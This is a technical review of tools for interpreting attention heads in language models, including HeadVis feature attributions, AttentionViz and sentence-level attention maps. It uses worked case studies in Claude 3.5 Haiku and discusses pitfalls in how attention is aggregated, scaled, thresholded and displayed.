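The LM Transparency Tool and Semantic Pathway both use attention weights without explaining what produces them. In the sentence about Mary and John, a user can see that a head carried information from "Mary" to the final position, but not why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John", a choice that determines the answer. Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem, since the model has to attend to one of the options. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called this the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

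HeadVis, the Anthropic tool from May 2026, breaks a head's attention scores down into features. It also shows how the head behaves across a large and varied set of texts, because a head that researchers know from one task often does other things elsewhere. Luger and colleagues demonstrated it on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku but report no user study.

### The views in order of use

The user starts with the scatter plot of heads. Heads at the extremes of a score often have a recognizable behaviour, so the plot is a quick way to find ones to examine. In the public code, every head score comes from the attention weights or the dot products behind them. A head's position in the plot therefore shows how it attends, but not how much the model's output depends on it.

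Clicking a dot opens the main view, which groups texts by how strongly the head attends in them, from the top tenth to the bottom tenth. Each token's shade shows the largest attention weight it gives to any other token, and hovering over a token shows which tokens it attends to. Pressing a key switches the shading to the largest weight each token receives. The shading ignores each text's first token, so an attention sink there doesn't obscure the other weights. HeadVis also lists the tokens that give and receive the most attention on average.

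For the next view, HeadVis selects the token pairs for which the head adds the longest vectors to the residual stream. It collects the query, key and output vectors for each pair. Kobayashi's score measures the length of the output vector. HeadVis then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and plots them along the first few. Separate clusters suggest that the head has several behaviours. The plot is a useful check on the attention patterns because tokens that look different to a reader can produce nearly the same vector inside the head.

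Finally, the user picks a query token and a key token and requests attributions. QK attribution lists the features that led the head to attend to that key token, and OV attribution lists what the head copied.

### From an attention score to pairs of features

The attention score is the scaled dot product of a query and a key, before the softmax turns it into a weight. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the query token and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the key token, the score is

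$$s=\frac{(W_Q\,x_q)\cdot(W_K\,x_k)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A feature dictionary rewrites each residual stream as a sum of features plus whatever the features miss:

$$x_q=\sum_i a_i f_i+r_q,\qquad x_k=\sum_j b_j f_j+r_k$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ measure how active the features are at each token. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,M_{ij}+\text{remainder},\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K f_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

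$M_{ij}$ depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary. It measures how well feature $i$ in a query matches feature $j$ in a key. The remainder contains every product that involves $r_q$ or $r_k$.

Suppose a head attends from the last word of a line of verse to an earlier line break, and two features are active at each token. The values of $M$ are 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3.

| | Key feature: line break after an "ee" sound (3) | Key feature: end of a verse (1) |
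|---|---|---|
| **Query feature: "ea" sound at line end (2)** | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| **Query feature: poem (1)** | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

The four pairs add up to 2.9. If the head's actual score is 3.4, the remainder is 0.5. A tool that sorts the pairs by absolute value would put the matching sounds first and the −0.6 pair second, so the user also sees what counted against attending there. With 100 active features at each token, there would be 10,000 pairs, and a short list could leave out much of the score even when the remainder is small.

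Kamath and colleagues developed this method at Anthropic in 2025, building on earlier uses of the same calculation. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier tried to learn new query and key features in matched pairs, so that each query feature could interact with only one key feature. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of that method's effect, and it was difficult to reproduce the attention patterns accurately. Kamath and colleagues instead used features that already described the residual stream, accepting a much longer list of pairs.

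They also calculated how much each head contributes to the connection between a source feature and a target feature:

$$\alpha\; a_s\, a_t\;\left(f_t^{\top} W_O W_V f_s\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, and the bracket measures how far the head turns the source direction into the target direction. OV attribution in HeadVis similarly pairs features at the attended token with features in the head's output. A head that copies names, for example, would have a large term for "Sally" at the source and "say Sally" at the target.

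### Evidence that the feature pairs matter

A list of feature pairs accounts for an attention score, but the model's output may not depend on that score. Kamath and colleagues therefore changed some of the features and checked how the output changed. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentioned an Aunt Sally and ended at the next "Aunt", and Haiku continued with "Sally". In the heads responsible, the score for "Sally" came partly from features for names in general and partly from features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" only in these heads' key computation, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead.

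They had to make this change in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Explaining one head's attention therefore explains only a small part of why the model wrote "Sally".

Another test shows why it is worth displaying negative pairs, which lower the attention score. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. The pair of yellow and banana features raised the score in the first group and lowered it in the second. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one on the query side shifted both groups' attention and changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No".

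*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined how a model produces "small" as the opposite of "large". Five attention links in late layers carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer, and features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. The paper reports agreement with Kamath and colleagues, who had studied a French prompt of this kind. The match may not be exact, because in their intervention on Haiku the "opposite" features acted on the query side, and suppressing them made the model produce synonyms of "small".

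### Fuzzy induction

Luger and colleagues found that, among heads with high induction scores, those in early layers mostly copied literally, while those in middle layers matched looser patterns. In one text, the main view showed strong attention from "gleam", although the word hadn't appeared earlier. Hovering over it showed that the head attended to the line break after "dream".

QK attribution explained the link. The top pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes ordinary induction in the same terms. A query feature for "the current token is X" matches a key feature for "the previous token was X", and the head then promotes whatever it finds at the key. The rhyme head works the same way, except that X is a sound instead of a token.

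The OV side worked as it does in literal induction, turning a feature for a line break into one for "say a line break". Only the rule for where the head attended was looser. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Their attention maps alone would show unexplained links between seemingly unrelated words, so attributions are most useful in these cases.

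### A head with three behaviours

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. One of the heads involved attends from a line break to an earlier one and helps measure that width. When Luger and colleagues opened this head in HeadVis, the main view showed two more behaviours. Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" to "1". It also attended from "ability" to "interpret" within "interpretability".

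The insight came from the attention patterns, and PCA supported it because the three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues coloured the points using simple rules about the tokens, such as a three-digit number directly after a "1", and PCA did not use these rules. The agreement is therefore better evidence than if they had defined the groups by looking at the clusters.

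Neither view showed exactly which years the head handles. QK attribution paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the particular three digits, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off.

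The failure occurs because attribution produces a separate list of pairs for each text, so a list for 1776 contains no information about 1987. More examples might not help, because a user would still have to notice that 13 particular years lacked strong links. Systematically changing the input revealed the limit without using any features.

### Answer selection

Kamath and colleagues found heads that pick the right option in multiple-choice questions. For example, when Haiku was given three possible years for the end of World War II, it chose "B", the option for 1945. Luger and colleagues revisited one of these heads. They found that a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question matched a key feature for "correct answer", and the OV circuit copied the option's letter.

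None of the head's strongest examples in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what linked the examples, and PCA showed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues had to rely on attributions, which showed a similar arrangement in sentiment classification and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key features marked some content as relevant, the query features indicated that the model was about to produce matching content, and the head copied the marked content.

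However, the individual features differed from one case to the next, so it was unclear whether the head had one general behaviour or many similar ones. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. The closest ones marked other kinds of relevant content. These features were almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the head produces similar keys for several features that the model otherwise represents separately. When the team ran the same test on a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features concerned years.

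Their best guess is that answer selection is one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced, since they examined only a handful of examples and have no precise description to test. Their caution is justified because "relevant content that the model is about to repeat" could describe almost any text in which a head copies something, which would make it hard to find a counterexample. A useful description would have to predict which of several relevant items the head attends to.

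### Same-set suppression

Another head in the middle layers attended mostly between places, people and sports teams. This was clear from the list of its top tokens, but its attention within the texts was confusing. The head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team for which Kidd is better known. Luger and colleagues entered their own sentences and found that "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. In a list of countries, "Europe" attended to Zambia.

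They then tested the idea on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

Luger and colleagues compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average country query and the average city key. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. On average, a country's query had a similarity of −0.47 to the keys of its own cities and 0.01 to the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's QK circuit reverses the relationship.

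This explains the constructed sentences better than it does ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples didn't involve places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The top pair in QK attribution was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key, although "a" has nothing to do with Zambia.

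When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. This supports the idea that the head suppresses links within the same set. But the median for the other 51 African countries, which also didn't match Zambia, was only 0.27, so a mismatch can't be the whole explanation for the high attention from "Ivory Coast".

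To find out how a Zambia feature had reached "a", they ranked earlier heads by their attention to "chikumbuso". This is the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word connected to the country. One of these heads attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote the same Zambia features that the later head read. An attention map of the later head could not have shown this, because the information about Zambia had moved to "a", a word that doesn't express it.

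Each of the four heads required a different mix of views, and two of the most precise results came from changing the text rather than looking at more examples. All these tests measured attention or internal vectors, so they didn't show whether Haiku's predictions would change if the same-set head or the line-width head stopped working.

### What the public version leaves out

The public release contains the HeadVis interface and specifications for two programs behind it. One prepares the patterns, scores and PCA plots, and the other answers live requests. Users have to write the working parts of both programs for their own model, and Luger and colleagues suggest asking Claude to write them. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code.

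QK and OV attributions also need a feature dictionary for the model. Without one, users still have the scatter plot, attention patterns and PCA. These were enough to find the three behaviours of the line-width head but revealed little about answer selection. The hosted demonstration includes ready-made attributions for a few of the published examples.

The release also leaves out two functions that the same-set study depended on. Anthropic's internal version lets users enter any text and rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The code specifies how a custom-text function should work, so users could add one, but they can't repeat the study with the unmodified public version.

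### AttentionViz

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already used maps of internal vectors to show a head's behaviour across many texts. It puts queries and keys on the same map, so that a query should lie close to the keys it attends to. HeadVis plots queries and keys separately.

A large dot product doesn't always mean a small distance, because a long key can have a large dot product with a query that is far away. Yeh and colleagues reduced this problem with two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. They shifted all of a head's keys by the same vector, so that the centre of the keys matched the centre of the queries. This adds the same amount to every score for a given query, which doesn't affect the softmax. Scores of 1 and 3 might become 6 and 8, for example, but the weights are still 0.12 and 0.88. They also multiplied all queries by a constant and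 divided all keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged.

After these adjustments, they measured the rank correlation between distance and dot product. A correlation of −1 would mean that closer pairs always have larger dot products; the average was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. The tool then uses PCA, t-SNE or UMAP to project the vectors into two or three dimensions, and this projection can distort the distances again.

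AttentionViz displays the maps of all 144 heads in a grid. Clicking a map enlarges it, and clicking a point opens its sentence in a drawing like BertViz's head view. In the maps of some BERT heads, the points formed spirals. When Yeh and colleagues coloured the points by position in the sentence, the colour changed steadily along the spiral, and they confirmed in the sentence view that each token attended to the next one. In the maps of heads that attended to other copies of the same word, the points clustered by meaning. A user can therefore guess a head's type from the shape of its map, as HeadVis users do from head scores.

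A researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed liked the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Their tool shows individual sentences but doesn't test what a head computes. It also omits value vectors, because Yeh and colleagues didn't know how to display them alongside queries and keys. HeadVis adds the head's outputs and can use features to explain individual links.

A shared map of queries and keys still has an advantage for some heads. In the same-set head, a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities once the averages are removed. AttentionViz's shift has a similar effect to removing the averages, so a shared map of countries and cities might have shown this pattern directly. Separate PCA plots can't show it, because they don't place queries and keys relative to each other.

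### Where PCA and feature pairs can mislead

PCA shows the directions in which vectors vary most, but these may not affect the attention score. Two clusters of queries could differ only in a direction in which the head's keys have no component, so the difference would not change the scores. Behaviours can also overlap on the plot but separate in directions it leaves out. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to suggest hypotheses rather than to test them. Since HeadVis plots only the pairs with the longest output vectors, a behaviour with short ones may not appear.

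QK attribution depends on how well its features capture the residual stream. When Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how Haiku forms its "correct answer" features, the parts of the residual stream that their dictionary failed to capture obscured the inputs from other tokens. Many models also encode position by rotating queries and keys according to their place in the text, so position affects the score without appearing in the residual stream. The basic formula then can't explain why a head prefers the nearer of two identical names, though Kamath and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to such models.

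Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the dictionary altogether. They gave Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B texts that place objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. A head can find the right box from the word "jam" itself or from the jam's place in the order of the list. To isolate order, they compared boxes whose place matched that of the queried object with boxes whose place didn't:

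$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{match}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\right]$$

The table $q\,k^{\top}$ contains the product of every entry of the query with every entry of the key. The subtraction leaves mainly the part that depends on order, usually in two or three directions. The same procedure gave nine or ten directions for the object's identity.

The team then split each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained part, and drew the parts as coloured bars for every token. In one text, the order part wrongly favoured box B and the identity part wrongly favoured box A. These errors would be hard to see in the final attention weights. Swapping both parts between two boxes moved most of the attention from one to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

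The bars are easier to read than a long list of feature pairs, and the unexplained part is always visible. But users have to know in advance what to look for, and this method would not have suggested a rhyme or a Zambia feature. The calculation also assigns any overlap between two sets of directions to whichever set it removes first.

### Competition between keys

Both methods explain one token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In the rhyme example, the line break scored 3.4. If its only competitor scores 0.4, the line break gets 95% of the attention. If the competitor scores 5.4, the line break gets 12%, even though its list of feature pairs is the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for every token, including pairs that lower a score, but the user has to find the important competitors by hand.

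A head could use this competition to apply a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by always scoring A higher than B. A user who looks at a link to B would see why B scored well, but not that the link depends on A being absent. Luger and colleagues want to know how often heads do this, since their studies examined one link at a time.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) simulates competition between features by scoring one query feature against every key feature in the dictionary and applying a softmax. This shows which features the head weights most heavily overall, but it can't predict the attention weights in a particular text, because there the softmax compares tokens with several active features each, and most of the dictionary is inactive.

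### Behaviours that don't match heads

Heads with several roles, like the line-width head, are probably common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 Small using features learned from attention outputs and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. HeadVis gives every head one dot, which suggests that a head is the natural unit to explain, but a single score or label describes at most one role of such a head.

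A head can combine several roles that later layers can still distinguish. A neuron in an MLP always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its roles, but a head can write in many directions, which lets later layers read its output for years separately from its output for line breaks. Luger and colleagues suggest testing this by building three heads that each have one of the behaviours and checking whether together they reproduce the original, but they haven't yet done so.

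A behaviour may also be spread across several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained features that could draw on the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features more often linked words that seemed unrelated.

Line breaking in Haiku is an example of heads sharing work. Gurnee and colleagues got their first clue from QK attribution, which paired a key feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters with a query feature for a current count of 35 to 50. They then found several heads that detect the approaching end of a line. One gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left, but others respond most at different distances, and their combined output distinguishes the two cases. A user who studied only one of these heads in HeadVis would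 conclude that the model measures the remaining space much less precisely than it does.

Each of those heads still makes sense by itself. Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear in several together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shared behaviours by splitting a model's weights into simple components that could cross the boundaries between heads. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the attention components typically spanned several heads. One pair of components responded to "it" followed by a verb such as "is". If larger models work the same way, HeadVis would spread parts of one behaviour over several dots in its scatter plot, with no way to show that they belong together.

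## Fitting many measures on one screen

A scatter plot with one dot per head is one way to make a model's attention small enough to look at. Every combined view needs some reduction of this kind, because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, count l × h × n² weights for l layers, h heads per layer and n tokens. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a text of 8,192 tokens, that gives

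$$32\times 32\times 8192^2\approx 6.9\times 10^{10}$$

At two bytes per weight, the attention weights take up about 137 GB, more than eight times as much as the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. The mask makes nearly half of the weights zero, but skipping those still leaves 69 GB. The screen is a tighter limit. One head's map has 67 million cells, while a 4K monitor has 8.3 million pixels. With a text of 100 tokens, the same model produces only 20 MB of weights, so tools built for single sentences could load all of them.

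### Why fast attention code discards the weights

Most models now run on code such as FlashAttention. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains why this code never stores a full attention map. The code reads the keys in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. For each query, it keeps the highest score so far, a running sum of the exponentiated scores and a partial output. A token's weight is its exponentiated score divided by the final sum, so the code can't compute any weight until it has read the last block. By then it has added the earlier blocks to the output and discarded their scores.

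In the toy head, the exponentiated scores of "the", "cat" and "sat" were 1, 7.39 and 2.72. If the first block contains only "the" and "cat", "cat" has a provisional share of 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. Adding "sat" lowers that share to the true weight of 0.67. The head's output is exact, but its weights never reach main memory.

Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a documentation page for a widely used model library, lists several fast implementations of attention and a basic one called "eager". The eager implementation is slower and uses more memory because it stores the full attention matrix. A tool that needs every weight usually has to use it.

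### Precomputing, recomputing and keeping a subset

A tool can prepare everything in advance for a fixed set of texts, as HeadVis does for its main view. The tool then responds quickly to clicks, but users can't examine a new text without another run.

A tool can also save the model's internal vectors, which take up storage in proportion to the text's length. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system that saves these vectors and computes logit lens readouts from them in one batch after the model has finished writing. For 1,500 tokens and 80 layers, with 8,192 numbers per vector, this takes about 2 GB for each type of vector, such as the attention outputs or the residual stream.

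A tool can also use saved vectors to recompute attention on demand. When a user clicks a token, the weights from that token across all 1,024 heads of the 32-layer model take up only 17 MB. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) recompute only the weights they need, and their whole attribution takes less than half as long as a forward pass.

Blum and colleagues instead changed the fast code to export only the weights above a threshold τ. A key's provisional share can only fall as more keys arrive, so the code can ignore any key whose share is below τ when the code reaches it. With τ = 0.7, it would keep "cat" at its provisional share of 0.88, then remove it in a final check because its final share is 0.67. Because a head's weights for one token sum to 1, at most 1/τ of them can reach the threshold. With τ = 0.05 and 8,192 tokens, one head exports at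 most 163,840 weights instead of 67 million. On Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, the average time between output tokens rose by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% when they recomputed the scores.

*Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes another variant of the fast code, which returns the total attention that each token receives. A tool can use these totals to list the most attended tokens, but not to draw links between tokens. The totals also tend to be higher for early tokens, because more of the text can attend to them. If a head spread its attention evenly over every visible token, the first of 8,192 tokens would receive a total of 9.6 and the last would receive 0.0001. A user could easily mistake the first token's high total for an attention sink.

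### Mean or maximum

A tool that shows one attention score per token has to combine the heads. Suppose a layer has four heads, and only the first attends to token A:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token A** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.7 |
| **Token B** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The mean ranks B first, while the maximum ranks A first. If head 1 finds the answer and the other heads follow a general pattern, the mean hides the important link. If head 1 does nothing useful, the maximum highlights noise.

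For Semantic Pathway, Singh and Mueller average over heads and then sum over layers:

$$\text{Influence}(t_i)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{Attn}^{(l,h)}(t_g,t_i)$$

Here $t_g$ is the generated token that the user clicked and $t_i$ is an earlier token. In GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, a single head that gives "France" a weight of 0.9 adds only 0.9 / 12 = 0.075 to the influence of "France". A first token that receives an average weight of 0.5 in every layer has an influence of 6, 80 times as much, so the tool would print it in the largest type.

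The formula may also describe the wrong step. A decoder model chooses each word at the position before it, so the attention weights from a word's own position show what the model attended to while predicting the next word. If the tool follows the printed formula, a user who clicks "city" sees attention that did not affect the choice of "city".

The better rule differed between two tests on other tasks, neither of which measured faithfulness. *Selecting What Matters* (2026) uses attention to pick the tokens that represent a long document in a search system. On Mistral-7B, the search score was 39.15 with the maximum over layers and heads, 35.71 with the mean over both, and 32.44 with every token used. Taking the maximum over layers and the mean over heads gave 38.75, so the choice of rule mattered more for layers than for heads. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026)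 combined a measure of attention spread over the tokens of an answer to predict whether the answer was correct, and the mean did slightly better than the maximum.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by learning a coefficient $\theta$ for each head:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,\text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the generated text gives to passage $s$. They randomly removed about half of the tokens from each of 2,000 examples, 32 times per example, and fitted the coefficients to predict how the probability of the model's answer changed. In the table above, a coefficient of 2 for head 1 and 0.1 for the others would give A 1.4 and B 0.69. Lowering head 1's coefficient to 0 would give A nothing and B 0.09.

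The fitting takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes, but it is done only once per model. The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from a method that makes many removals for every new answer. On Phi-3.5-mini, they remained accurate even though averaged attention did badly. The individual weights therefore contain information about influence that averaging discards. But since Cohen-Wang and colleagues train and test the scores on removals, any distortion in the removal test also affects the scores.

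### From tokens to sentences

Seo and colleagues built SAVIS, a tool that shows attention between sentences. Their example is a Wikipedia article with 2,233 tokens in 50 sentences, which reduces a map of 5 million cells to 2,500. The score for two sentences is the maximum over layers, token pairs and heads:

$$\text{ISA}(S_a,S_b)=\max_{h}\;\max_{i\in S_a,\,j\in S_b}\;\max_{l}\;\alpha_{l,h}(i,j)$$

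The paper defines $\alpha$ as the softmax multiplied by the value vector. That product is a vector, so it has no maximum unless the formula also includes a measure of its size. The tool's example code uses the attention weights the model returns, and the scores in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so the value vector was probably included in the formula by mistake.

The maximum can easily make two sentences look strongly connected, because a single high weight determines the score. In a model with 1,024 heads, two sentences of 20 tokens have 400 token pairs and 409,600 weights between them, and longer sentences have even more chances to produce a high weight. A previous-token head can also connect every sentence to the one before it, because the first token of a sentence attends to the last token of the previous sentence.

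This may explain one of the paper's examples. SAVIS gave a score of 1.00000 to the connection between a model's final rating and the concluding sentence of its reasoning, and Seo and colleagues took this to mean that the conclusion had affected the rating. It may well have, but the two sentences are adjacent, so a previous-token head could produce the same score regardless of their content. Seo and colleagues also report stronger connections between sentences when the prompt leads the model to reason in steps. Each extra step adds another adjacent pair, which could produce some of this pattern even if the reasoning didn't affect the model's output.

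Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, average the attention weights over all token pairs and keep the heads separate. One weight of 0.9 among 400 pairs adds only about 0.002 to the mean, so a precise link between two words can disappear. When they measure how much attention a sentence receives from later ones, they leave out sentences fewer than four apart, which removes the effect of adjacent sentences.

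They applied this to 20 maths solutions written by a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model and found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state a plan or reconsider a step. The attention a sentence received from the 16 most focused heads had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with its measured effect on later sentences, so even a careful sentence map is a weak guide to which sentences mattered.

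### Scaling and colour

A change of colour scale can make an object fade from a heatmap without its score falling. *Pyramid Token Pruning for High-Resolution Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows an attention heatmap of an image in which a walnut is visible under the mean but almost absent under the maximum, and concludes that the maximum overlooks some objects. But the maximum of several weights can't be lower than their mean, so the more likely explanation is that other parts of the image gained more and the colour scale stretched to fit them. Token B, for example, scores 0.3 under both rules, but if the darkest colour marks the highest score, B has full colour under the mean and only 43% under the maximum.

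Scaling each head separately causes the opposite problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show three heads, with each head's weights divided by that head's maximum. This makes the patterns easy to compare, but a head whose highest weight is 0.02 looks as strong as one whose highest weight is 0.9.

The same choice arises for head scores. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) divides each score either by the total for its layer or by the total for the whole model. Suppose the heads in one layer score 1 and 3, and those in another score 40 and 60. Scaling by layer gives 0.25 and 0.75 for the first layer and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, so the head that scored 3 now ranks first, ahead of the one that scored 60.

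A shared scale can also be unfair. Seo and colleagues use the same colour scale to compare their map of 50 sentences with a map of 2,233 tokens, and the sentence map is much clearer. In the token map, the average weight in the last row is 1 / 2,233, or about 0.0004, while the maximum rule raises the sentence scores. Some of the added clarity therefore comes from the formula rather than from structure in the attention.

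Relevance scores can be negative, unlike attention weights. If a tool stretches scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.6 across a scale from white to red, the zero gets a quarter of the full colour and looks like weak support. A scale with two colours and a neutral midpoint at zero avoids this. Using absolute values would make the −0.2 look like support.

Logit lens panels can have a similar problem. To save memory, Desai and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring tokens at each layer and calculate probabilities among those alone. If the top five have true probabilities of 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, the panel shows the first as 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The ranking is right, but an early layer that spreads probability over many tokens appears to put a fairly high probability on one. Desai and colleagues describe the probabilities as conditional on the selected tokens, and a display needs to label them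 that way too.

Readers also misjudge scores shown as colour. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that people judge a coloured word relative to the other words on the screen, and that the length of a word affects how important they think it is. A long word has a larger coloured area than a short one with the same score. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effect of word length again in longer texts, even when the scores were random. Bars next to the text avoid the problem of area and have fixed end points at 0 and 1. Semantic Pathway's use of type size probably makes the area problem worse, since doubling the type size of a word quadruples its area.

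### Thresholds

A fixed threshold affects short and long contexts differently. If a head spreads its attention evenly, each link from the tenth token has a weight of 0.1, and each link from the thousandth has a weight of 0.001. With a threshold of 0.05, the tool would show links from the first 20 tokens and none from the rest. The opening of the text would look densely connected, even though the head spreads its attention evenly throughout.

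*Selecting What Matters* adjusts its threshold for passage length by keeping a token only if its score exceeds a multiple of what it would get if attention were spread evenly. In a passage of 512 tokens, each token would get about 0.002, so a multiple of 1.75 sets the threshold at about 0.0034. Seo and colleagues instead used fixed thresholds of 0.10 for one set of documents and 0.25 for another. A link with a score of 0.2 would appear in the first set but not the second, so users can't compare the number of links between the two.

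Hiding weak links often does little harm. In *Kascade* (2025), the 256 most attended tokens received 95% of the attention in almost all layers and heads. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also answered a set of questions as accurately as usual when every layer except the first could use only the top 2.5% of tokens. But when a head gives 95% of its attention to a single attention sink, the hidden 5% may contain every link that carries content.

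When heads differ in which links they score as strong, a tool can show everything that any head selects. *SelKV* (2026), a method for shrinking a model's memory of earlier text, uses this rule. A display using it would keep both A and B. But with many heads, the combined selection can grow too large. *SelKV* then trims it by mean score, which would remove A before B.

The safest display also shows users what is missing. If Blum and colleagues' code runs out of space for weights above the threshold, it marks the output as incomplete. A visualization could similarly show the share of attention it hides for each token.

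### Linked selection and overviews

When a user selects a word in linked panels, the selection has to refer to the same thing in each. Panels can show different steps of the computation, as in Dodrio, and may also divide the text differently. If an attribution panel scores "visualization" as one word but the model reads it as two tokens, the tool has to combine two attention weights to link the panels. Adding the weights favours words with many tokens, and averaging them can hide a high weight on one token.

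Selection can also make two measures seem to agree more than they do. A user who always clicks the token with the most attention and then checks its attribution will find many cases where both are high. That user never sees the tokens with high attribution and little attention, which would show the limits of the attention view. A simple remedy is to let the user start from either measure.

Most tools for long texts begin with an overview and add detail on request. In SAVIS, the user starts with a plot of sentence pairs, hovers over a dot to read the two sentences and then opens their token weights, if necessary in BertViz. Each dot shows a maximum across layers and heads, but not which layer or head it came from. The paper's example code for the full token map selects the last layer, so a user may follow a bright dot to a map where nothing stands out because the real link is in a different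 layer. Storing the layer and head with each maximum would solve this.

Semantic Pathway saves space in its overview by showing only the layers where a token's vector changes most, but omitting the other layers makes the change look more abrupt than it is. Singh and Mueller also keep the earlier tokens in their original order when the user clicks a new output, even though the most influential tokens differ each time. Sorting by influence would move the words around and make the two outputs harder to compare.

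### Models with closed weights

All of these views require access to the model's internal values. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can inspect attention in their own models, but people who use those models through a website or API receive only text and sometimes token probabilities, so they can't read or recompute the attention weights. Running an open model on the same prompt shows that model's attention, which may be quite different from the closed model's.

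Outside users can still change the input and see how the output changes. Bogdan and colleagues developed a version of this for reasoning texts. They stop the model before a given sentence, let it continue 100 times and keep the continuations in which the next sentence has a different meaning. They compare the final answers with those from runs that include the original sentence. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that carried out a calculation.

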